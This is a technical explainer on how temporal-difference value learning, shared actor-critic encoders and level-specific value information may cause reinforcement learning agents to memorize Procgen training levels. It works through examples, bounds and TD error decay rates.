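# How temporal-difference value targets drive memorization in reinforcement learning encoders

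## Background on value learning, shared encoders and training levels

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Many agents learn together which action to take and how much reward to expect from the current situation. The reward prediction helps the agent learn which actions to take by giving it something to compare outcomes against. However, agents that train on a limited set of game levels often play those levels well and new ones badly, and several studies from 2020 to 2022 attributed part of that failure to how agents learn to predict reward. Exact predictions may depend on details that identify the level, such as its background or the time left in it. Temporal-difference learning, the usual way to learn these predictions, may also push a neural network towards treating every situation as a separate case.

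### Values and the targets that train them

At step $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$, and the agent sees an observation of it, usually an image that may omit part of the state. The agent's policy $\pi$ maps the observation to a probability for each action. The agent samples an action and receives a reward $r_t$ (often zero), and the environment moves to $s_{t+1}$. An episode is one run of this loop, from a starting state to the end of the game. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor $\gamma$, usually slightly below 1. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) uses a $\gamma$ of 0.999 for its main algorithm. With this value, a reward of 10 is worth 9.05 from 100 steps away and 3.68 from 1,000.

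The value function is the discounted sum of future rewards that the agent can expect from a state under its policy:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[G_t \mid s_t = s\right], \qquad G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $G_t$ is the Monte Carlo return, the total discounted reward that the agent collects from step $t$ to the end of the episode. Once the episode ends, $G_t$ can serve directly as the value target, the number that the value network's output $V(s_t)$ is trained to match. These targets are correct on average, but each one is noisy because a lucky event late in an episode changes the target of every earlier state.

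Temporal-difference (TD) learning keeps only the first reward and lets the network fill in the rest. Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, give the one-step update, which in the notation used here is

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t, \qquad \delta_t = \underbrace{r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})}_{\text{TD target}} - V(s_t),$$

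with a step size $\alpha$. The difference $\delta_t$ is the TD error. Researchers call this use of the network's own later estimates inside its target bootstrapping. It cuts the noise and spares the agent the wait for the end of the episode, but as long as the estimate at $s_{t+1}$ is wrong, the target is wrong too.

Between the two extremes lies a family of mixtures. The $n$-step return takes $n$ real rewards and then bootstraps, and the $\lambda$-return averages over all $n$, with weights that a parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 controls:

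$$G_t^{(n)} = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} + \gamma^n V(s_{t+n}), \qquad G_t^{\lambda} = (1-\lambda)\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\lambda^{n-1}G_t^{(n)}.$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives back the TD target, and as $\lambda$ approaches 1 the mixture approaches the Monte Carlo return.

In a corridor of three states, an agent walks from A to B to C and receives a reward of 10 for leaving C, which ends the episode. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the Monte Carlo return from A is 8.1 from the first episode on. If a new network outputs zero everywhere, the one-step TD target is 10 at C but 0 at both B and A. Once the network has fitted C, the target at B becomes 9, and once it has fitted B, the target at A becomes 8.1. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the first target at A is already 7.3. All three methods converge to the same value, which depends on how far away the reward is, but the TD target changes during training even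 though the agent's behaviour does not.

An agent that wants to improve needs to know whether an action was better than its usual choice. The advantage measures this. If $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards, then $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$. The standard estimator comes from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, and sums discounted TD errors:

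$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}.$$

Adding $V(s_t)$ to this sum gives the $\lambda$-return. *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists $\hat{A}_t + V(s_t)$ as the value target of PPO, the algorithm used in most of the experiments on this question. At the usual setting, $\lambda = 0.95$, this target is not close to a Monte Carlo return over long distances. A reward 100 steps ahead enters the target directly with a weight of only $0.95^{100}$, about 0.6 per cent (before discounting), and any further influence it has on the target comes through bootstrapped estimates.

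### One encoder, two losses

In an actor-critic agent, the actor chooses actions and the critic estimates values. When the input is an image, both need an encoder, the layers that turn the observation into features. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) describes the two layouts in use. In the first, a shared encoder $\phi$ with parameters $\eta$ turns the observation $o$ into one set of features $z = \phi_\eta(o)$, which feeds two small output heads, one for the policy and one for the value. In the second, the actor and critic have separate encoders and each compute their own features.

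*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which alternates between collecting data and training on it. The current policy plays for a fixed number of steps in many copies of the environment, and the algorithm computes an advantage estimate for each step. Several passes of gradient descent over that batch then raise the probability of actions with positive advantage and lower it for the others. To limit how much the policy changes, PPO removes the incentive to push the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one outside a narrow band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. The critic meanwhile minimizes the squared difference between its prediction and the value target $y_t$, and a small entropy bonus keeps the policy from settling on one action too early. PPO then discards the batch and collects a new one.

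If the encoder is shared, PPO has to add these terms into a single loss, with a coefficient $c_1$ on the value error. The gradient that reaches the encoder's parameters is then

$$\nabla_\eta L = \underbrace{-\nabla_\eta L^{\text{policy}}}_{\text{actor (with entropy bonus)}} + \underbrace{2c_1\bigl(V(s_t) - y_t\bigr)\nabla_\eta V(s_t)}_{\text{critic}}.$$

Value learning can alter the policy's features through the second term. Whenever the critic's prediction is wrong, gradient descent adjusts $\eta$ so that the features carry more of the information the prediction lacked. The policy head receives those same features at the next step, whether or not they are useful to it. Separate encoders remove this term for the actor, but the critic still influences the actor because the advantages that train it come from the critic's estimates.

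Sharing an encoder between the policy and the value function saves computation. It also helps the encoder learn visual features, because policy gradients are sparse and noisy on images and the value loss provides a denser signal, according to Raileanu and Fergus (2021) in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. The overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes sharing as a trade-off, because a dominant value loss can produce features that predict returns well but are poorly suited to improving the policy.

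### Procgen and the generalization gap

Most of the evidence comes from Procgen, a benchmark of 16 simple video games that Cobbe and colleagues built at OpenAI. All the games use $64 \times 64$ colour images and 15 actions. In CoinRun, the player runs to the right, past saws and chasms, to reach a coin. In Heist, the player collects coloured keys to open the locks in front of a gem. A level is one instance of a game, which a program generates from a random seed. The seed identifies the level and determines its layout, artwork and background, and the position or timing of enemies. A level stays fixed for an episode, and all levels of a game have the same rules and goal.

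The protocol restricts training to a finite set of level seeds and tests on the full distribution. Cobbe and colleagues recommend 200 training levels and 25 million steps at the easy difficulty, and 500 levels and 200 million steps at the hard difficulty. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) still uses the easy version unchanged. Some studies make the task more demanding. Lyle, Rowland and colleagues trained on only 10 levels in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022). At the easy settings for PPO, each batch contains 256 steps from each of 64 parallel games, so a full run takes about 1,500 rounds of playing and fitting, each with new value targets.

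The generalization gap is the average return on training levels minus the average return on unseen levels. In the original experiments, it was large in most games, and agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close it. Cobbe and colleagues also ran a variant in which every episode followed the same fixed sequence of levels. The agents looked competent on the first several levels, but testing them with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing general about the game.

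A small gap can mislead, because the agent may simply play badly everywhere. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) therefore recommends reporting the return of a uniformly random policy alongside the gap. In Heist, the agent's return on unseen levels was indistinguishable from chance at 8 million steps and had not improved by 25 million, when the agent scored 6.94 on training levels against 3.54 for random play. The rule for picking actions at test time also matters. In Miner, the same networks scored 5.93 on unseen levels when they sampled from their action probabilities and 0.60 when they always took the likeliest action, while random play scored 1.17. The exact Miner figures deserve little weight, because the runs stopped at 8 million steps, about a third of the recommended length, and had only three seeds for each of two encoders (the long Heist runs had six).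 They are still reason enough to check that two papers used the same rule before comparing their gaps.

### Memorization and interference

Memorization here means fitting training states or levels one by one, so that learning about one carries little over to others. Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, compares it to knowing the multiplication tables by heart without knowing how to multiply. The quantity that makes the idea measurable is interference, the effect that an update made on one state has on the predictions or loss at another. For a small gradient step on state $s$, whose value target is $y$, the prediction at another state $s'$ changes by roughly

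$$\Delta V(s') \approx \alpha\,\bigl(y - V(s)\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta V(s)^{\top}\nabla_\theta V(s'),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the network's parameters. Bengio and colleagues call the inner product at the end function interference. When it is positive, a correction at $s$ moves the prediction at $s'$ in the same direction. That helps if both predictions were too low, and does damage if one was too low and the other too high.

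A lookup table stores one value for each state. Its gradient at $s$ is nonzero only in the entry for $s$, and its gradient at $s'$ only in the entry for $s'$, so the inner product of the two gradients is zero. The table can fit any set of training values perfectly, but each update leaves every other entry unchanged, so a state the agent never visits keeps its initial value. Lyle and colleagues note that a training update has to change the agent's behaviour on unseen states before any generalization can occur. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. A model with a single parameter that outputs the same value everywhere has interference between every pair of states, but it is useless because it cannot distinguish them.

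Interference is a relation between states, often two states of the same level, while the generalization gap compares whole levels. A network could apply what it learns at one moment of a level to the next and still treat each level separately if it relied on level-specific features, which help to identify the training level the agent is in. Garcin and colleagues prove an upper bound on the gap that grows with the amount of information about the level in the actor's features. The bound guarantees a small gap when there is little such information, but it doesn't show that a lot of it produces a large gap.

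### Three candidate causes

Three properties of value learning could each lead to memorization, and ordinary PPO has all of them.

- **Content of the target:** the correct value of a state may depend on facts about the particular level, such as how long it still takes to finish, so that even a perfect learning method would reward level-specific features.
- **Bootstrapping:** targets built from the network's own unfinished estimates may be so inconsistent between neighbouring states that the network learns to keep those states apart.
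- **Moving targets:** a network that has to fit one set of targets after another may keep traces of the early ones in its features, whatever the targets contain.

Bootstrapping makes targets move, as the corridor example showed, but targets also move without it, since Monte Carlo returns change when the policy improves. The table shows which of the three are present under several ways of training a network.

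| What the network learns | Value as content | Bootstrapping | Moving targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD targets, policy still learning | yes | yes | yes |
| TD targets, policy frozen | yes | yes | yes, until the estimates settle |
| Monte Carlo returns, policy still learning | yes | no | yes |
| Monte Carlo returns, policy frozen | yes | no | no |
| Outputs of a finished value network | yes | no | no |
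| Action probabilities of a finished agent | no | no | no |

Monte Carlo training with a frozen policy is the clearest test of whether the content of the value targets causes memorization. If the network still learns level-specific features in this setting, neither bootstrapping nor moving targets can be the cause. Comparing this setting with Monte Carlo training under a changing policy helps show the effect of moving targets, although the changing policy also visits different states. Raising $\lambda$ in steps reduces bootstrapping without changing the true values, but it also makes the targets more stable.

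Other kinds of evidence are less specific about causes. Probing a trained encoder can show that it contains level information, but reveals little about how that information got there. Separate encoders keep the entire value loss away from the policy's features, so an improvement is evidence about value learning as a whole. Post-training policy distillation, the last row of the table, trains a freshly initialized network to reproduce a finished agent's action probabilities, which removes all three causes at once. Lyle and colleagues attribute its benefits to both the absence of TD gradients and the use of stationary targets, but comparing the original agent with its distilled copy cannot show how much each contributes.

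## Why accurate value prediction calls for level-specific information

Two situations can have the same best action but different values. Raileanu and Fergus base their case against the value target on this fact, and illustrate it with two levels of Ninja, a Procgen game in which the player travels right to reach a goal worth 10 points. The opening screens of the two levels show the player, the bombs and a platform in equivalent positions. Only the background and wall colours differ, and moving right is the best action in both. But an agent trained with PPO finishes the first level, which has a black background, in 24 steps, and the second, which has a blue one, in 50. The first opening screen therefore has the higher value, because the reward is discounted over fewer steps.

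Neither screen shows the goal or how far away it is, so the critic can only estimate the length of the level from the scenery. This works reliably within a fixed set of training levels. If the levels with black backgrounds happen to be short, for example, the critic can predict value from the background colour. But that correlation is an accident of which levels are in the training set, so it doesn't help the critic on a new level. Raileanu and Fergus point out that an agent can choose the right action on the opening screen of a new level even though it cannot predict its return from that screen. They call this mismatch the policy-value representation asymmetry.

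### What the critic gains by recognizing the level

Suppose the two levels come up equally often and the encoder maps both opening screens to the same features. The critic must then make the same prediction for both. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of the two values, and the error that remains is

$$\left(\frac{V_1 - V_2}{2}\right)^2.$$

The table gives this error for two common discount factors. The figures are calculated from the step counts and the reward; Raileanu and Fergus do not report them.

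| | $\gamma = 0.99$ | $\gamma = 0.999$ |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the 24-step level | 7.86 | 9.76 |
| Value of the 50-step level | 6.05 | 9.51 |
| Best single prediction | 6.95 | 9.64 |
| Squared error that remains | 0.82 | 0.016 |

An encoder that separates the levels removes this error, so the error measures the incentive to learn level-specific features. The incentive is about 50 times larger at 0.99 than at 0.999. Raileanu and Fergus trained their Procgen agents at 0.999, where the difference in length between these two levels hardly matters to the critic. Levels of 240 and 500 steps would restore the incentive to about 0.81. (Their runs also normalize rewards, so the ratio between the two columns means more than the absolute errors.)

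Levels also differ in difficulty, which probably matters more than length at a discount factor of 0.999. If the agent always finishes the short level but fails the long one 30 per cent of the time, the values become 9.76 and 6.66, and the squared error from treating them alike rises to 2.4. Failure rates like this are realistic. PPO averaged 7.3 on Ninja's training levels in Raileanu and Fergus's experiments, and since an episode's reward is either 10 or 0, about a quarter of episodes failed. The more unevenly those failures are spread across levels, the more a critic can reduce its error by identifying the level.

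The policy gains much less from level-specific information. Standing still for one step only delays the reward, so its advantage is $-(1-\gamma)V$. At a discount of 0.99, that is $-0.079$ in the short level and $-0.061$ in the long one. The advantages differ by 0.018, while the values differ by 1.81. Standing still is a mistake in both levels because both advantages are negative.

A shared encoder that represents the background lets the policy head use it. The head could learn to ignore the background, but it trains on the same few levels, where the background may also predict which actions led to reward. Experiments are needed to test whether agents generalize worse for this reason.

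### The argument does not depend on bootstrapping

The values in the table are Monte Carlo returns, so a critic trained without bootstrapping would have the same incentive to tell the levels apart. Raileanu and Fergus also write the target for their separate value network as the full discounted return. Freezing the policy would stop the targets from moving, but the incentive would remain because it comes from what the value target contains.

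However, bootstrapping can temporarily change the size of the incentive. With $\lambda = 0.95$ and $\gamma = 0.999$, a new critic that outputs zero everywhere produces $\lambda$-return targets of 2.85 and 0.73 for the two opening screens, because distant rewards have little weight in the target. Predicting the same value for both screens then gives a mean squared error of at least 1.12 instead of 0.016. The difference shrinks as the critic's estimates for later states improve. This calculation holds the two trajectories fixed, but a real agent rarely reaches the goal early in training, so it shows only that bootstrapping could exaggerate differences between levels.

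### When the argument lapses

Raileanu and Fergus expect their argument to matter most in environments with partial observability, a set of goal states and episodes of varying length, such as navigation through different layouts. It weakens or fails under several conditions:

- **The screen shows the whole level.** The critic can then work out the distance to the goal from what is visible, using features that also apply to new levels. A network might still memorize, but accurate prediction no longer requires it.
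- **All levels are equally long and equally hard.** Equivalent screens then have equal values, and a critic loses nothing by treating them alike.
- **The observation does not reveal the level.** If the two opening screens were identical in every pixel, no encoder could separate them. The error of 0.82 would remain whatever the network learned, so training would not favour level-specific features. An agent with memory could still identify the level from what it had seen earlier in the episode.
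- **The agent trains on an unlimited supply of levels.** Background colour then stops predicting length, unless the game's generator links the two.

### Measuring level information

Garcin and colleagues restate the argument in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let $L$ be the training level that an observation comes from and $Z$ the features that the encoder computes from the observation. Then

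$$I(Z;L) = \sum_{z,\ell} p(z,\ell)\,\log\frac{p(z,\ell)}{p(z)\,p(\ell)} = H(L) - H(L \mid Z),$$

where $H(L)$ is the uncertainty about the level before seeing the features and $H(L \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With 200 equally common levels and natural logarithms, $I(Z;L)$ lies between 0, when the features reveal nothing about the level, and $\ln 200 \approx 5.3$, when they identify it. Features that reveal only which of ten equally common backgrounds is on screen narrow the choice to 20 levels and score $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.) When Garcin and colleagues measured trained Procgen agents with separate encoders, the critic's features scored higher than the actor's.

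This is the quantity in their upper bound on the generalization gap:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{training levels}}[V^\pi] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{all levels}}[V^\pi] \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\; I(Z_A;L)}.$$

The left side is the gap, measured from the start of a level. On the right, $|L|$ is the number of training levels, $Z_A$ is the actor's features, and $D$ is a constant such that no value exceeds $D/2$ in magnitude. Ninja's values lie between 0 and 10, so $D = 20$, and with 200 levels the right side becomes $\sqrt{4\,I(Z_A;L)}$. The bound is 4.6 if the features determine the level perfectly and 3.0 if they encode only the background. In Raileanu and Fergus's runs, PPO scored 7.3 on Ninja's training levels and 5.9 on the full distribution, a gap of 1.4. The bound falls below 1 only if the features contain less than 0.25 nats of information about the level.

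The bound is false, not just loose, if $I(Z_A;L)$ means information about which training level the agent is in, which is how Garcin and colleagues describe and measure it. When an agent trains on a single level, its features carry zero information about which training level it is in, because there is only one. The inequality would then guarantee perfect generalization from one level. It also fails for large training sets. Suppose an agent recognizes each of 10,000 training levels, replays a stored solution and fails everywhere else. Its generalization gap is close to 10, but $I(Z_A;L)$ cannot exceed $\ln 10{,}000 \approx 9.2$, so the upper bound is at most 0.86.

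The proof goes wrong where it adapts a bound from *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues, 2020). The earlier bound has the same form, but it uses the mutual information between the learned policy and the whole training set, which measures how much someone could find out about the 200 levels by inspecting the finished policy. It also concerns an average over randomly drawn training sets. Garcin and colleagues reason that the policy cannot contain more information than the features because it is computed from them. This is true of the policy's output on a given screen, but the learned policy also includes an output head fitted to the same levels. Knowing which of the 200 levels a screen comes from is also different from knowing which levels make up the training set.

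The original bound is also hard to use because, with the same Ninja numbers, it falls below the largest possible gap of 10 only if the policy contains less than 25 nats (36 bits) of information about all 200 levels together. A neural network can store far more than that. $I(Z;L)$ is still a useful description of what an encoder has learned. A high value means that the features let a policy treat levels separately, but a low value does not guarantee a small gap.

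### Value information that is specific to a level

Some of what features reveal about value applies to every level, and some of it only helps because it identifies the level. Garcin and colleagues separate the two with an identity from information theory:

$$I(Z;L) = \underbrace{I(Z;V) - I(Z;V \mid L)}_{\text{level-specific value information}} + \; I(Z;L \mid V).$$

$I(Z;V)$ is the total information that the features carry about value, and $I(Z;V \mid L)$ is the information they carry about value once the level is known. In the Ninja example, the level determines the value of its opening screen, so the conditional term is zero and all the value information is level-specific. But a feature that measures the distance to a visible goal remains informative after the level is known, because the agent could be anywhere in the level.

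They use this identity to derive a lemma that $I(Z;L)$ rises with the amount of level-specific value information. The lemma holds only if the identity's last term stays fixed. For example, an encoder that already identifies every level can learn more about value without increasing $I(Z;L)$. But for an encoder that starts without level information, the identity makes precise the Ninja argument that learning the values of equivalent screens in different levels means learning something about which level is which.

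Value learning does not necessarily harm the policy if the information it adds applies across levels. Garcin and colleagues found that some algorithms benefit from training the actor's encoder to predict values on large, varied batches, and they attribute the benefit to such information.

### An assembly line where the actor and critic need different features

Garcin and colleagues also describe a task in which the best features for the actor are useless to the critic, and vice versa. An agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. It sees the specifications for the parts, the parts on the line, and which part is up for inspection. A level fixes the specifications and the number and order of the parts. Correct decisions earn a higher reward than mistakes. The episode ends after the last part, or earlier if the agent accepts a defective one.

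They call an encoder optimal for the actor or the critic if it lets that component perform as well as possible with the fewest distinct feature values. The actor needs only two, one for parts to accept and one for parts to reject. The critic needs one for each possible state value. Under the best policy every decision is correct, so the value of a state depends only on how many parts are left. If a correct decision earns 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the values with one, two and three parts left are 1, 1.9 and 2.71. A state with a good part and a state with a defective part have the same value if the same number of parts remain, so the critic's optimal encoder gives them the same features.

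A policy that receives only the critic's features therefore has information about its position on the line, but not about whether to accept the current part. According to Garcin and colleagues, its best response is to reject everything so that the episode does not end early. Whether that is best depends on how many parts are defective. Suppose a line has three parts, correct decisions earn 1, mistakes earn nothing, and there is no discounting. If half of all parts are defective, rejecting everything earns an average of 1.5 and accepting everything earns 0.88. If a tenth are defective, the averages are 0.3 and 2.44. In both cases the policy earns less than the 3 points available to an agent that can see the defects, so the argument still holds.

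The conflict arises because each ideal encoder discards all information irrelevant to its own objective. A larger shared encoder could represent both the number of parts left and whether the current part is defective, but it risks overfitting. If only one training level has three objects on the line, and the triangle in that level is defective, the agent can learn to reject triangles whenever it sees three objects. This rule works in training but fails in a new level with different specifications.

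Even the actor's ideal features carry a little information about the level. If a tenth of the parts are defective in one level and three tenths in another, a "reject" feature is evidence for the second. If the two levels are equally common, the features provide 0.03 nats of information about the level, out of a possible 0.69. Garcin and colleagues prove that some level information is unavoidable whenever the features occur at different rates in different levels, so driving $I(Z;L)$ to zero would sometimes discard information the actor needs.

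### Policies also gain from recognizing levels

In the two Ninja screens, the best action is the same whatever the level, but in other cases it can depend on the level. Bertran and colleagues studied what happens when an agent plays the same levels repeatedly. In their analysis, a fixed level is deterministic, so the same sequence of actions always produces the same result. An agent that recognizes the level can therefore memorize a sequence, like a speed-runner who takes a running jump because they know the landing place is clear. A player who is new to the level has to be more careful. The agent can recognize a level by its background or by its layout, for example if only one training level has two enemies before the first platform.

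They prove that a policy that uses only what the agent can infer about the current state may score lower on the training levels than one that also identifies the level, but may score higher on new levels. Their example is a slot machine with several arms, whose outcomes are fixed in advance for each level. Suppose one arm pays 1 with probability 0.6 and nine others pay 1 with probability 0.3 (numbers chosen for illustration). The best general policy always pulls the first arm and earns 0.6 per pull. But in a training level, at least one of the ten arms pays on 98 per cent of pulls, so an agent that memorizes which arm to pull next earns 0.98 per pull there. On a new level, the memorized sequence earns about 0.36.

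Bertran and colleagues found the same reversal in CoinRun, using agents with memory and 500 training levels. The table shows average scores out of 10.

| Agent | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training on 500 levels | 9.74 | 7.47 |
| With a penalty on large weights and randomly masked images | 9.36 | 7.99 |
| With an ensemble of policies | 9.54 | 8.23 |
| Training on unlimited levels | 9.14 | 9.05 |

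The standard agent, trained on 500 levels, did better on those levels than the agent trained on unlimited levels, but worse on new ones. On the training levels it solved, it also reached the coin an average of 4.65 frames sooner, in episodes of 45 to 50 frames. On new levels, the difference was only 1.5 frames. Both differences varied widely between levels, but the pattern is consistent with speed-running.

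The ensemble also provides some independent support for the asymmetry between policy and value. Bertran and colleagues split the training levels into ten groups and gave each group its own policy and value heads on top of a shared encoder. The average of the ten policies collected all the training data. By the end, the policy heads were very similar (their weights had a cosine similarity of about 0.92, where 1 means the same direction), while the value heads varied more. Bertran and colleagues expected this, because values can differ between levels whatever the policy does. However, the policy heads were similar partly because they shared data collection, since they were less alike when each policy collected its own data.

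Policy learning can therefore reward level-specific features even without the value loss, so removing that loss from the encoder cannot be expected to close the whole generalization gap. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) go further in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, arguing that part of the gap would remain no matter which features the agent learned. In their example, a robot must find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95 per cent of the time, or read a map that shows the right enclosure. The robot can learn to read every map in its training zoos perfectly, so ordinary training favours the map. But if it misreads more than 5 per cent of new maps, looking through the windows would work better.

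The map contains everything the robot needs, so the task is fully observed in the usual sense. Ghosh and colleagues point out that a robot trained on a limited set of zoos is still uncertain how to read a new map, which has the same effect as hiding the otters' location. They prove that an agent's expected return on new levels equals its return in a partially observed problem, which they call the epistemic POMDP. In each episode of that problem, the agent acts in an environment drawn at random from all those consistent with its training, without knowing which one.

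To show how standard training handles this uncertainty, one experiment turned image classification into a game in which the agent repeatedly guesses the label of one picture and loses 1 point for each wrong guess. An agent trained with deep Q-learning either guessed correctly at once or repeated a wrong answer indefinitely. An agent that ruled out labels that had already failed did equally well on training images and better on new ones. If an agent is 80 per cent sure of one label and 20 per cent sure of another, it loses an average of 0.2 points by ruling out the first label after a failure, but 20 points by repeating it in an episode limited to 100 guesses.

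These results concern policies, but the same uncertainty plausibly affects value learning. A picture of a whole maze determines the length of the shortest route, yet 200 mazes may be too few for a network to learn how to compute that length. Memorizing the value of each maze could then be the easier way to fit the targets.

Ghosh and colleagues trained four PPO policies on overlapping samples of Procgen training levels, penalized disagreement between the policies, and combined them into one. The combined policy scored higher than ordinary PPO on unseen levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same on BigFish. With only 50 training mazes, ordinary PPO's score on unseen mazes fell during training and ended below that of its initial random policy. The combined policy avoided this decline.

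## What mathematical analysis of temporal-difference learning predicts

Fitting correct values can lead an encoder to learn level-specific features, whichever method is used to learn the values. Lyle and colleagues argue that bootstrapping adds a separate problem before the values become correct. In their analysis, TD learning quickly learns how a state's value differs from the values of the states that follow it, but takes much longer to learn the average they all share. Early value targets can therefore vary more sharply from state to state than the true values do, and a network that fits them may learn to represent neighbouring states differently.

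### Smoothness over transitions

The analysis fixes a policy $\pi$. Let $P$ be the matrix whose entry $P(s' \mid s)$ is the probability that one step under this policy leads from $s$ to $s'$. Lyle and colleagues define the expected variation of a function $V$ as

$$\rho(V) = \sum_s \Bigl|\, V(s) - \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\,V(s') \Bigr|$$

and call $V$ smooth if this is small. The neighbours of a state are the states that can follow it, whatever they look like. When a character walks through a door into a new part of a game, the frames before and after may have little in common, but they are one step apart, so a smooth function gives them similar values. The definition compares a state only with the average of its successors. A state worth 5 that leads to states worth 0 and 10 with equal probability adds nothing to $\rho$.

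An eigenvector of $P$ is a pattern of values $v$ that is only multiplied by a constant when each state's value is replaced by the average over its successors, so $Pv = mv$ for some number $m$, the eigenvalue. Each state's value then differs from the expected next value by $(1-m)v(s)$, so $m$ measures smoothness. From one step to the next, the value stays the same on average if $m = 1$ and changes sign if $m = -1$. When $P$ has a full set of eigenvectors, any value function is a sum of such patterns, and the error in each can be followed separately.

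### Which errors TD learning corrects first

Take a lookup table, and update every entry equally often in small steps. Monte Carlo learning moves each entry straight towards its true value, so on average every error shrinks as $e^{-t}$. (One unit of time $t$ is $1/\alpha$ updates of each state, or ten updates at a step size of 0.1.) TD learning moves the entries towards the one-step TD target instead:

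$$\frac{dV}{dt} = R + \gamma P V - V,$$

where $R$ lists the expected reward in each state. The true values satisfy $V^\pi = R + \gamma P V^\pi$. Subtracting this from the equation above leaves an equation for the error $E = V - V^\pi$:

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = -(I - \gamma P)E.$$

Multiplying an eigenvector of $P$ by $P$ scales it by its eigenvalue $m$, so the error along that eigenvector shrinks as $e^{-(1-\gamma m)t}$. The rate $1 - \gamma m$ is lowest for the smoothest eigenvectors.

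The smallest example has two states, A and B, between which the agent alternates forever. Suppose it earns 1 for leaving A and nothing for leaving B, with $\gamma = 0.99$. The chain has two eigenvectors. One is the average that A and B share, with $m = 1$ and a rate of 0.01. The other is the difference between them, with $m = -1$ and a rate of 1.99. TD learning therefore corrects the difference 199 times as fast as the average. Starting from zero, the estimates after one unit of time are:

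| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| TD learning | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Monte Carlo learning | 31.8 | 31.4 |
| True values | 50.25 | 49.75 |

The TD estimate for A is two and a half times the estimate for B, although their true values differ by only 1 per cent. The estimates have reached 86 per cent of the true difference between A and B but only 1 per cent of the true average, which takes 69 units of time to get halfway to its correct value.

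A mistake that both states share barely affects the TD error. If both estimates are too high by 1, both targets are too high by 0.99, so the TD error is only 0.01. If A is too high by 1 and B is too low by 1, the TD errors are 1.99 in size. Lyle and colleagues prove that, when the eigenvectors are orthogonal, the squared TD error is a sum over patterns in which each squared error has the weight $(1-\gamma m)^2$, where $m$ is the pattern's eigenvalue. In this chain, the squared error in the difference between the two values has almost 40,000 times the weight of the squared error in their average. Lyle and colleagues also claim that the sum is an upper bound when the eigenvectors are not orthogonal. This is false in general, because errors along two similar patterns can reinforce each other, but the decay rates don't depend on that bound.

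They illustrate the rates on MountainCar, a standard task in which a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They divided positions and velocities into a grid, ran tabular TD learning, and compared the 25 smoothest patterns with 25 jagged ones that had negative eigenvalues. The error shrank faster along the jagged patterns. The value function itself was mostly smooth, with one sharp edge. In her thesis, Lyle reports that smooth patterns usually make up most of a value function, so TD learning tends to be slowest on the largest part of the function.

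### Longer returns weaken the effect

PPO trains its critic on $\lambda$-returns, not on one-step TD targets. Lyle's thesis gives the corresponding equation for the whole table:

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = -\Bigl(I - (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\lambda^{k-1}\gamma^k P^k\Bigr)E.$$

The thesis does not work out the rate for a single eigenvector, but it follows by replacing $P^k$ with $m^k$ and summing the geometric series:

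$$1 - \frac{(1-\lambda)\gamma m}{1-\gamma\lambda m} = \frac{1-\gamma m}{1-\gamma\lambda m}.$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives back the one-step rate, and $\lambda = 1$ gives a rate of 1 for every pattern, as in Monte Carlo learning. For the chain of A and B, the rates are:

| $\gamma$ | $\lambda$ | Rate for the average | Rate for the difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 | 1.99 | 199 |
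| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.168 | 1.026 | 6.1 |
| 0.999 | 0 | 0.001 | 1.999 | 1,999 |
| 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.0196 | 1.026 | 52 |

The last ratio is large because the average is slow, so strict alternation matters little. If the agent instead moved to A or B at random, the difference would have $m = 0$ and a rate of 1, and the ratio would be 51.

Lyle and colleagues took the settings for their Procgen agents from Raileanu and Fergus, who used a discount of 0.999, but they do not state $\lambda$. If they used PPO's usual value of 0.95, the relevant ratio is 52, which is about 38 times smaller than in the one-step analysis but still far above the Monte Carlo ratio of 1.

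PPO also keeps its targets fixed during each round of fitting. If the critic fitted them exactly, each round would multiply an error by one minus its rate. At $\gamma = 0.999$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, the error in the difference would nearly vanish in the first round, while the error in the average would shrink by 2 per cent a round and take 116 rounds to fall by 90 per cent. A full run at the easy setting has about 1,500 rounds, so for a fixed policy the jagged phase would take up less than a tenth of training. The argument for memorization therefore requires either that this early phase has lasting effects or that each improvement in the policy restarts it.

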